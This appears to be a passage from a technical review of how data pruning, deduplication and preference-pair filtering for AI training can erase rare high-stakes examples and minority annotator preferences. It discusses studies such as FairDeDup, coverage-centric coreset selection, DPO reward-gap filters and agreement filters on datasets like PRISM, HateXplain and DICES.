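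That headline result is an unfavourable case. Across the sentence pairs that people rated closest in meaning, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. But deduplication deletes anything above the similarity threshold, even if a paraphrase would be closer, and similarities between sentences and their negations ranged from 0.6 to 1.

Embeddings often do contain the missing information. In a model that matches images with text, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length. For two embeddings of equal length, that gives a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. The change is consistent enough to detect but small compared with what the sentences share. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a larger gap in an audio model, where negating a sound changed the embedding only 12% as much as naming a different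 sound. Cao improved the handling of negation without retraining by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can help too. Neither paper tested its method on deduplication or on other small differences, such as a changed dose.

Pruning can also use labels to define redundancy. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Southeast Asia, removes training examples whose label is easy to guess from individual words. That rule would probably keep both the overdose and unfinished messages, because they share nearly all their words but have different labels.

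Ignoring labels could also erase minority preferences. If 100 annotators judge the same two answers about moving away from ageing parents, the dataset has 100 records with identical text. Deduplicating by text alone keeps one of them. If 80 annotators preferred the same answer, a record chosen at random has an 80% chance of containing the majority's judgment. This follows from the method, but none of these studies tested it on preference data.

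### Choosing which duplicate to keep

Which near-duplicate is kept barely affects average accuracy, but it can affect groups of people differently. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained image-text models on three datasets: about 375 million captioned images from the web, half of those images chosen by SemDeDup, and half chosen by their own method. They measured how well the models recognised 52 classes of people, mostly occupations. The table shows the gap in recall between two groups, in percentage points, averaged over the 52 classes and for the class with the largest gap. Recall is the share of pictures of a class, such as nurses, that the model labels correctly.

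| Groups compared | Full data: average / worst | SemDeDup: average / worst | FairDeDup: average / worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

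SemDeDup widened the gender gaps but slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary across repeated training runs, so differences of half a point may be due to chance, but the fall from 24.8 to 15.3 points is less likely to be.

FairDeDup finds duplicates in the same way as SemDeDup but differs in how it chooses which one to keep. Developers first list the concepts they want to protect. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and represented each by the average embedding of three short captions. Within each cluster, the method tracks the average similarity between each concept and the images kept so far. For the next group of duplicates, it finds the concept with the lowest average and keeps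 the image that matches it best. If the images kept so far from a cluster of doctors are mostly of men, the next one kept is likely to show a woman.

To check which images were kept, the researchers ran both methods on a smaller dataset with demographic labels. People outside the largest gender group made up 32.92% of the original data, 31.91% after SemDeDup and 32.29% after FairDeDup, which gives retention ratios of 0.97 and 0.98. The differences between the methods were consistent over ten repetitions but small. We can also infer little from these results about a group that makes up 0.2% of a dataset, since the group measured here made up about a third.

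FairDeDup protects rare high-stakes examples only if their concepts are on the developers' list, and only as well as the embedding model recognises those concepts. A developer could add "overdose", but if the model barely separates a message reporting an overdose from one denying it, the method will often keep the wrong message. FairDeDup also changes which member of a group is kept without increasing the number kept, so the forty accident reports would still be reduced to one.

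### Choosing a subset that covers the data

Instead of deleting copies, a developer can start with a few examples and add more until the subset is large enough. Greedy k-centre selection adds whichever example is farthest from everything chosen so far:

$$u = \arg\max_{i \notin s}\; \min_{j \in s}\; \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

where *s* is the current selection and Δ the distance between two examples. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it to decide which images people should label. The aim is a small covering radius, which is the largest distance from any example to its nearest chosen one. The greedy rule's radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

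This rule picks isolated examples early because they are far from everything else. Sener and Savarese considered this sensitivity to outliers a weakness and built a more robust version that can leave up to 0.01% of examples uncovered. In a dataset of 200,000, that is 20 examples. A random sample of 200,000 ChatGPT messages would contain about that many with signs of psychosis or mania. The robust version could still choose or cover those messages but isn't required to.

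A determinantal point process also favours examples that differ from each other, by giving each possible subset *Y* a probability

$$P(Y) \propto \det(L_Y)$$

where *L*_Y is the table of similarities between the subset's members. For two examples with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², so it is close to 1 for unrelated examples and 0 for copies. Finding the best subset exactly is too slow, so developers usually add one example at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the determinant's logarithm most. They can also multiply the similarities by quality scores, to favour examples that are both good and different.

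Both methods can miss the overdose message. Suppose the budget is three messages and both methods start with the unfinished message. K-centre selection next adds the farewell message, at a distance of 1.18 (the distance between embeddings of length 1 is √(2 − 2*s*)). It then adds the paraphrase, which is 0.49 from the nearest selected message, instead of the overdose message, which is 0.28 away. The determinantal process makes the same choices, because adding the paraphrase gives a determinant of 0.20 and adding the overdose message gives 0.07. If both methods start with the overdose message, they leave out the unfinished one.

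Sener and Savarese prove that a small covering radius limits the average loss on the full dataset, but their proof assumes that the model fits the chosen examples perfectly and that the correct label changes gradually with distance. The second assumption fits the tablet messages poorly, since a routine question and an emergency are very close together. The bound also applies only to average loss.

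### Covering the range of difficulty

*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses coverage to explain why keeping only the hardest examples fails when little data remains. Easy examples tend to lie in dense regions, where most future cases will fall, and heavy pruning can remove them all. The researchers measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image in CIFAR-10. With 70% of the data kept, the distance was about the same for forgetting scores (0.492) and random pruning (0.496). With 10% kept, it was larger for forgetting scores (0.631) than for random pruning (0.589). To limit the effect of outliers, they excluded test images that the full-data model misclassified, so this measure ignores many unusual cases.

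Coverage-centric Coreset Selection spreads its budget, the number of examples to keep, across the whole range of difficulty. It discards a fixed share of the hardest examples, then divides the remaining difficulty scores into 50 bands of equal width. Starting with the band that has the fewest examples, it gives each band an equal part of the remaining budget and picks examples at random within it. If a band has too few examples to fill its part, the remaining bands share the leftover budget.

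Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, the budget is to keep 100 and, for simplicity, there are three difficulty bands. The method first deletes the hardest 300 examples. If the remaining 700 consist of 20 hard, 80 medium and 600 easy examples, an equal share of the budget is 33 per band, so all 20 hard examples are kept. The other 80 places are split equally between the medium and easy bands, with 40 each. The method therefore keeps 100% of the hard band, 50% of the medium band and about 7% of the easy band, but none of the hardest 300. It tends to keep rare examples that fall just below the difficulty cutoff and deletes all those above it.

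The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, using forgetting scores.

| Share kept | Random | Highest forgetting scores | Coverage-centric selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 94.33 | 95.36 | 95.40 |
| 30% | 90.94 | 90.56 | 92.97 |
| 10% | 79.04 | 34.03 | 85.70 |

Spreading the budget was not enough by itself. With 10% of the data kept, it reached 59.35% accuracy without discarding the hardest examples, still well below random pruning. Zheng and colleagues discard these examples partly because some are mislabeled, but also because a small budget is better used on dense regions. They chose how many to discard by trying different values. At 10% kept, the best setting deleted the hardest 30% of CIFAR-10 and the hardest 50% of CIFAR-100 before selection.

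Some of those images will be rare but correctly labelled. If 200 of the 400 crisis conversations fell in the discarded range, the method would remove all 200, whereas random pruning to 10% would keep about 20 of them. The bands don't prevent this because they cover levels of difficulty, not topics. The reported gains are in average accuracy on image datasets, so they don't show whether the method helps or harms rare cases.

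### Instruction data

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared determinantal point processes with deduplication and other methods in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*. They selected 10,000 of 50,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. In the table, the first number is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding. The second is the percentage of the fine-tuned model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

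| Selection | Alpaca | UltraChat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 23.0 / 21 | 22.9 / 64 |
| Random | 21.6 / 18 | 22.6 / 57 |
| Deduplication | 22.8 / 19 | 23.0 / 58 |
| Determinantal process, using gradients | 21.7 / 26 | 23.3 / 58 |
| Longest responses | 23.4 / 39 | 22.7 / 64 |

Selecting for diversity helped on Alpaca, the more repetitive dataset, but made little difference to GPT-4's preferences on UltraChat. GPT-4 preferred the results of keeping the longest responses on both datasets, partly because it tends to prefer long answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that random selection may be adequate for a dataset that is already diverse. If 400 of 200,000 conversations involved a crisis, randomly selecting 20% of the dataset would keep about 80 of them.

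The result also depends on how similarity is measured. The gradient version compares how examples would change the model's weights, after scaling every gradient to the same length. Without the scaling, GPT-4 preferred only 8% of the Alpaca model's answers, and these averaged 34 tokens instead of 104. The paper measures a dataset's diversity by comparing it with random points on a sphere, so a dataset can score well without containing any examples of emergencies.

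None of the studies in this section measured coverage of high-stakes cases. Li, Zhou and colleagues come closer than most to measuring coverage of topics, because they sort web pages into 105 categories adapted from Google's advertising system. But a pruned dataset can cover medicine thoroughly and still have lost every message from someone who has taken an overdose.

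## Pruning preference pairs by reward margin and loss

The methods covered so far score single texts or images. A preference pair records a choice between two responses, so developers can also measure how well that choice agrees with a model's scores. Several filters delete or reverse pairs where the choice and the scores disagree, and annotators who consistently hold a minority preference will produce many such pairs.

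### How preference pairs train a model

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, which gives every response a number, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high numbers. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, the *reward margin* is

$$m = r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)$$

where *r* is the reward model's score. The function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts the margin into the probability that an annotator prefers *y*₊, and training minimises the average of −ln σ(*m*). A negative margin means that the rejected response has the higher score.

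The other way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the chatbot in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. The *implicit reward gap* is

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]$$

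where β is a constant that developers choose. The gap is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(Δ), so the gap does the same job as the margin.

Both losses are lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the labels. For the question about ageing parents, where 100 annotators split 80 to 20, the model would give the majority's answer (the one based on ambition) a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The two answers swap places in a record from the minority, so the margin is −1.39 and the loss is 1.61, compared with 0.22 for a record from the majority.

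If a filter deletes the 20 minority records, the other 80 are unanimous, and training pushes the probability from 0.8 towards 1. The same happens if the filter reverses the 20 labels.

### Deleting pairs with a high loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a preference dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times, averaged the losses for each pair, and deleted the pairs with the highest averages. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels based on GPT-4's ratings, they kept the half with the lowest average losses.

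Including the harder half lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models. The win rate is the share of 805 test prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's response above GPT-4 Turbo's. On the standard version of the same test, AlpacaEval 2, the filter raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 15.5% to 25.3%. Models trained on the filtered data tend to write longer responses, but the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 18.2% to 24.9%.

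Most of the deleted labels were probably not wrong. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset, performance dropped just as before. They conclude that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

A filter tuned for a small model may therefore delete pairs that a larger model could learn from. Huang and colleagues similarly found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones missed. The deleted pairs could include some about a rare kind of crisis, because a model trained on half the dataset has seen few similar pairs. Gao and colleagues did not report whether the deleted pairs included such cases.

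### Deleting pairs with a negative margin

A simpler rule deletes every pair in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how often that happens in five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels, so the rule would delete the other 20–30%. The match was higher in the fifth, which contains only code. Many of the mismatches may be near-ties, since most margins in HelpSteer, one of the four, were close to zero.

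Djuhera and colleagues combined this rule with filters for well-written prompts and high-scoring responses to build a dataset called UltraMix. The first version was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best existing dataset, and gave slightly better average results on 14 benchmarks. But only 5.8% of its prompts were reasoning prompts, compared with 19.0% in TuluDPO, and 28.5% were information-seeking prompts, compared with 48.6%. (Another count in the paper puts TuluDPO's information-seeking share at 38%, so these figures are rough.) Performance on instruction-following and code tests fell.

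The benchmarks revealed the loss because they covered those skills. With 20,000 more pairs, obtained partly by accepting prompts of only average quality, a Llama model's average score rose to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. No benchmark in the set measures whether a model represents a minority's preferences, so a similar loss there would have gone unnoticed.

### Keeping pairs with a small gap

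In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite of Gao and colleagues' rule. They compute each pair's implicit reward gap with an existing DPO-trained model and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. These pairs have the highest loss under that model, because the DPO loss falls as the gap grows.

Qi and colleagues argue that the gradient contains the factor σ(−Δ), up to a constant in the exponent. This factor is near 0 for a large positive gap, ½ for a zero gap, and near 1 for a large negative gap. The model therefore learns little from pairs with large positive gaps. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because they suggest a reversed label, but they rank pairs by the signed gap rather than its absolute value. As a result, pairs with negative gaps rank first and are the most likely to be kept.

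Models trained with DPO on the selected 10% did better than models trained on the full data in seven of eight comparisons. Reward models trained on the same 10% did better on 11 of 20 scores from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their safety scores were higher for all four datasets, but their reasoning scores were lower for all four.

If the scoring model disagreed with as many labels as Djuhera and colleagues' reward model did, every pair in the selected 10% would have a negative gap. Reward models trained on these selections still scored 71–76% overall on RewardBench, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Such scores would be hard to explain if most of the contradicted labels were wrong.

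Other results on which pairs to keep are mixed. Qi and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method, keeping 10% of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, it did worse than random selection for DPO but better for training reward models. However, Gao and colleagues had kept half of that dataset for DPO and found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairs with small reward margins worked poorly in DPO.

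In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum margin between the two responses' ratings from one point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The length-controlled win rate hardly changed, staying between 36.6% and 39.0%. A developer who watched only that win rate could delete nearly every pair of some rare kind without noticing.

### Keeping, dropping or flipping by agreement

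Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also used pairs that other filters would throw away. They collected 40 million preference pairs and first built a smaller set whose labels people checked using search engines and language models. They trained a "gold" reward model only on the human-checked pairs, and another on pairs labeled by language models that had seen similar human-checked examples.

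Of the remaining tens of millions of pairs, they kept those whose label the gold model agreed with, and so did either the other reward model or a group of language models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million selected pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

Liu and colleagues compared samples of these decisions with human judgments. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had flipped. Agreement was much lower for two older reward models, at 69–72% for kept labels and 57–61% for flipped ones. By this measure, an older model would introduce an error in about four of every ten labels it flipped.

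The 92% is good evidence that the filter corrects ordinary mistakes, but little evidence of how it treats minority preferences. If the people doing the check share the majority's view, they will approve of the filter replacing a minority's choice with the majority's. The automatic stage excluded pairs that already had human labels. Those pairs went into the first stage, where people and language models judged pairs again and the researchers could also reverse rejected labels.

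### Cutting outliers

Some developers delete pairs at both ends of the scale. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains visual question-answering models on pairs that the models generate themselves. It keeps a pair only if both responses have a perplexity below a threshold and the difference in their log-probabilities falls within a set range. The perplexity rule could remove a pair because one response contains slang or unusual terms, regardless of which response the annotator preferred. The range's effect on dissenting labels depends on whether the range includes negative values.

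### One dissenting pair under each filter

To compare the filters, suppose every model involved has learned the 80-to-20 split on the question about ageing parents, and that 10% of the pairs in the dataset have negative margins and half have margins below 1. The table shows what happens to one record from each side. The two ranges at the bottom are invented, and the table treats margins and gaps as equal.

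| Filter | Minority's record (margin −1.39) | Majority's record (margin 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the half with the lowest validation loss | Deleted | Kept |
| Delete negative margins | Deleted | Kept |
| Keep the 10% with the smallest signed gap | Kept | Deleted |
| Flip labels that both reward models contradict | Flipped | Kept |
| Keep margins between −2 and 2 | Kept | Kept |
| Keep margins between 0 and 2 | Deleted | Kept |

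Suppose one of the 80 annotators clicked the wrong button. The resulting record has the same prompt, preferred response and rejected response as a record from one of the 20 who disagreed. Any score computed only from the text and the label is the same for both records, so a cutoff that removes the mistake also removes the real disagreement.

Recent methods refine the scores but still don't separate labeling mistakes from minority preferences. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts pairs into those with correct labels, reversed labels, or no useful preference, but a label that is right for one group and wrong for another fits none of these types. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reweights pairs instead of deleting them. It scores the agreement between label and model from −1 to 1, and the minority's record gets −0.6 whether or not it is a mistake.

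Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, instead estimated how much each training pair hurt a reward model's predictions on 100 validation pairs. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that harmful pairs probably go against the consensus in the training data, which could be equally true of errors and minority preferences.

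More information about the annotator can help separate errors from dissent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) deletes only logical contradictions, such as a pair whose preferred response is labeled "normal" and whose rejected response is labeled "good". This works if the same person supplied the preference and the quality labels. If other people supplied the quality labels, a minority's choice can also look like a contradiction.

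### The case for removing contradicted labels

Preference datasets contain many errors. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite a 2024 estimate by Yang Gao, Alon and Metzler that 20–40% of preference data is noisy, and *PORT* (2026) gives a similar range for labelling errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in some common datasets at nearly 50%, but calls label noise ambiguous in this field because preferences are subjective. Some of the estimated noise may therefore be disagreement rather than error.

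Other cases are more clearly errors. PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in it where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One PRISM response answers a question about slices of cheesecake and then switches to program code. Deleting pairs in which annotators preferred such responses by mistake protects everyone, including minorities.

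The better benchmark scores are also real, but most of these benchmarks can't detect the loss of a minority preference. Liu and colleagues note that most preference benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels. Other benchmarks require consensus. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. It also gave annotators explicit criteria to reduce cultural and individual variation. This makes sense for testing whether a model can follow criteria, but it leaves little disagreement to measure.

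Even a benchmark with every annotator's label could miss the change if it reported only accuracy. On the question about ageing parents, a reward model that gives the ambition answer a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.99 both choose that answer, so both match all 80 majority labels and none of the 20 minority ones. Only a test of the probabilities themselves would show that the second model's 0.99 is well above the 80% of labels that favour the answer.

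### Keeping the labels that a global model contradicts

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual rule. The team wanted a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. For each country, they deleted the pairs on which this model agreed with the country's annotators, reasoning that the pairs on which it disagreed show what is distinctive about the country.

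They also reduced the influence of the strongest contradictions, using the weight

$$W = \min\left(e^{m/\beta},\, 1\right)$$

where *m* is the margin under the global model and β is a constant, different from the one in DPO. With β = 1, the minority's record about ageing parents gets a weight of 0.25, and a record with a margin of −3 gets 0.05. Oh and colleagues' reason is that a label is more likely to be an error the more strongly the global model contradicts it. A minority preference that differs sharply from the majority's therefore loses most of its influence, although the filter keeps it.

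One of Oh and colleagues' examples shows how hard such pairs are to interpret. A South African annotator asked how many countries use the death penalty. One response answered 53, and the other began by explaining that a precise number was difficult to provide. The annotator gave them 85 and 30 points, but the global model scored them −0.06 and 1.02. The negative-margin rule would delete this pair because its margin is −1.08, while their method keeps it with a weight of 0.34. The annotator may have wanted a direct answer, which has little to do with South African culture.

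The table shows average percentage accuracy across the seven countries, using a small global model from OpenAssistant. The last column covers only test pairs whose labels the global model contradicts.

| Training data for each country | All test pairs | Contradicted test pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Contradicted pairs only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
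| Contradicted pairs only, weighted | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Contradicted pairs and weak agreements, weighted and tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Reversing the filter without weighting made the models much worse overall. This resembles Dharmasiri and colleagues' result on toxic comments, where a model trained on the hardest 10% learned nearly the opposite of the right rule. With weighting, models trained on the reversed filter's selection did as well overall as those trained ordinarily, and were 13 points more accurate on the contradicted pairs. Weighting all the pairs without filtering lowered accuracy on the contradicted ones to 18.2%, so giving dissenting labels less weight can also suppress them.

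A high score in the last column may mean that a model has learned errors or extreme views, so Oh and colleagues don't treat it as a success in itself. Tuning raised overall accuracy slightly but removed most of the gain on contradicted pairs. In a separate comparison that used weighting in both cases, the tuned filter scored 63.7% and a random selection of the same size scored 60.3%. This suggests that the choice of pairs mattered as well as their number.

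The overall gains are small and uneven. The largest was for Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%, but the paper's percentages are consistent with a Mexican test set of only about 122 pairs, so the gain amounts to about eight pairs. With a larger global model, Tülu 3, the weighted filter averaged 61.4%, below the 62.9% from training on all pairs.

Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with national survey answers. On a measure where 100 means a perfect match, the average for four countries rose from 83.0 with the global model to 89.7, though the score for Australia fell slightly. The researchers chose those four partly because the method had worked best there on PRISM.

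### Whether anyone has measured minority retention

None of these studies measured how often pruning keeps pairs from annotators who consistently hold a minority preference. A language model labeled many of the datasets, such as UltraFeedback, so those datasets have no minority annotators.

Oh and colleagues' figures come closest. The OpenAssistant model contradicted 40.8% of their training pairs from the seven countries, so a filter that kept only agreements would have retained about 59%. On the test pairs, the model agreed with 51.6% of labels from Mexico and 64.1% from South Africa. The same filter would retain those shares of each country's test pairs, but there were so few Mexican pairs that chance could account for much of the difference.

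The figures don't include a retention ratio against the majority, because Oh and colleagues left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treat as the majority. Nationality is also a poor proxy for minority preference, since many Mexican annotators will share the majority's view on a given question and some Americans will disagree with it.

A filter could delete many pairs even if its reward model was trained on a varied population. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled preferences of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model's preferences matched 64% of their labels, so deleting every pair where they differed would remove 36%. Separating the errors from the minority preferences in that 36% would require checking which annotators repeat the same dissent on similar questions, and PRISM's annotator IDs make it possible to attempt this. The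 split may also depend on the reward model, since *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found statistically significant differences between the scores that reward models give on PRISM.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, likewise describes the loss of minority values in reward models as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The evidence is more direct for filters that remove whole annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that some spam filters are far more likely than others to remove annotators who disagree but aren't spammers.

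## Removing items on which annotators disagree

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports how 104 people in the United States judged a conversation between a person and a chatbot. The person suggests that they look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Sixty-one raters called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence against Black Americans may explain the gap.

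If developers take a majority vote, the conversation enters the training set as "unsafe", the label that 59% of raters chose. If they instead keep only items on which at least 70% of raters agreed, they delete the conversation and lose the warning. The majority vote preserves the warning partly because of who took part, since a pool that answered like the 25 White raters would not have produced a majority for "unsafe".

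Chance also matters, because most datasets have only a few raters per item. Three people drawn at random from the 104 would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 63% of the time. All three would agree about 23% of the time, so a rule that requires unanimity would usually delete the conversation. About 4% of the time, the rule would keep the conversation and label it "safe".

### Four ways to handle a split

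Developers can drop contested items, drop annotators they consider unreliable, reduce each item's ratings to a majority label, or keep every rating. Only the first two are data pruning. Majority voting keeps every item but discards the outvoted ratings, so it can still erase a minority preference.

An agreement filter needs a measure of how split the ratings are. The simplest is the share of raters who chose the most popular label. Another is label entropy:

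$$H_{\text{label}} = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

where *q*_c is the share of annotators who chose label *c*. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1.10 when ratings split evenly between three labels. The lynching-tree conversation has a label entropy of 0.88. The value would be the same if 61 people had said "safe" and 35 "unsafe", so a cutoff on label entropy takes no account of whether most raters saw a danger.

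The table compares the four operations on this conversation and on the question about moving away from ageing parents, where 80 of 100 annotators preferred one answer and 20 the other.

| Operation | Lynching-tree conversation | Question about ageing parents |
|---|---|---|
| Drop items with less than 70% agreement | Deleted | Kept, with all 100 judgments |
| Drop annotators who often disagree with others | Kept, with fewer ratings | Kept, probably without most of the 20 |
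| Majority vote | Kept as "unsafe"; 43 ratings discarded | Kept with the majority's answer; 20 judgments discarded |
| Keep every rating | Kept, with 104 ratings | Kept, with all 100 judgments |

Dropping annotators can hurt a minority, depending on how developers decide who is unreliable. On the question about parents, each of the 20 disagrees with 81% of the other annotators, while each of the 80 disagrees with 20%. If the same people split the same way on many questions, dropping annotators who disagree with others too often would remove the whole minority. Testing whether annotators agree with themselves would keep the minority, because its members choose consistently.

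Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer over and over, or took an unusually short or long time. They then inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand and removed 31 raters. The manual check is a safeguard, but whoever does it still has to guess whether an unusual pattern comes from carelessness or a sincere opinion.

Filtering by agreement is common. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers that deal with annotation, lists low disagreement with other raters among the usual criteria for choosing annotators. The public version of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, leaves out samples with high disagreement. *Omni-Reward* dropped from its benchmark the 15% of items on which three PhD students in computer science disagreed. Agreement within such a narrow group is weak evidence that other people would agree.

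### Why annotators disagree

Dropping contested items is easiest to justify if disagreement mostly comes from mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this using individual ratings from two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the full HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred each response.

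The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table leaves out a few of the less common causes.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
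| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

An agreement filter applied to these datasets would therefore mostly remove disputes about style and unclear requests, where little is at stake. On MultiPref, it would also remove many disputes about refusals, where a wrong answer can do harm. Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the contested pairs. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses and didn't check whether annotators would make the same choice again. A difference in length gives people a reason to disagree, but doesn't prove that a particular annotator consistently prefers short answers.

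They also trained reward models on the two datasets. One type, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, learned to score responses on the dataset's five-point scale. Its scores for a pair's two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them considered the pair a tie. The average gap was thus almost as large for contested pairs as for agreed ones.

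Keeping every rating did not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between a reward model's scores for two responses could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Ordinary reward models trained on these datasets had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, whether they had learned from majority labels or from every rating. A reward model can in theory learn an 80-to-20 split among annotators, but these models did not learn such splits well enough to recognise them in new pairs.

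### What a strict agreement filter removes

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* analyses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, the crowdworkers disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. Based on the paper's counts, a filter that required unanimity would keep 51% of the test posts overall but only 32% of the offensive ones, a retention ratio of 0.63. The ratio would be 0.98 for hateful posts and 1.27 for normal ones. A model trained on data filtered this way would get relatively few examples of posts that are offensive but not clearly hateful.

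Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these splits. In 43% of the contested test posts, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or just offensive. HateXplain also records which words each annotator marked as the reason for a label. Among pairs of annotators who disagreed in this way, 58% had marked sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some had marked exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same content but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. Because each post had three annotators and the paper has no information about their backgrounds, its results can't distinguish cultural differences from personal ones or rule out that some labels were mistakes.

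Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for group differences in the DICES dataset, which Homan and colleagues had also studied. They used 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Homan and colleagues had the same number of conversations but 104 raters, so the larger pool may include people whom Homan and colleagues had removed as unreliable.

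Oesterling and colleagues described each conversation by a list of features, such as "false factual claims" or "the model changes the subject". For each rater, they then learned simple rules that use combinations of these features to predict when that person says "unsafe". They did the same for the majority label within each demographic group and in the whole pool, and compared the rules.

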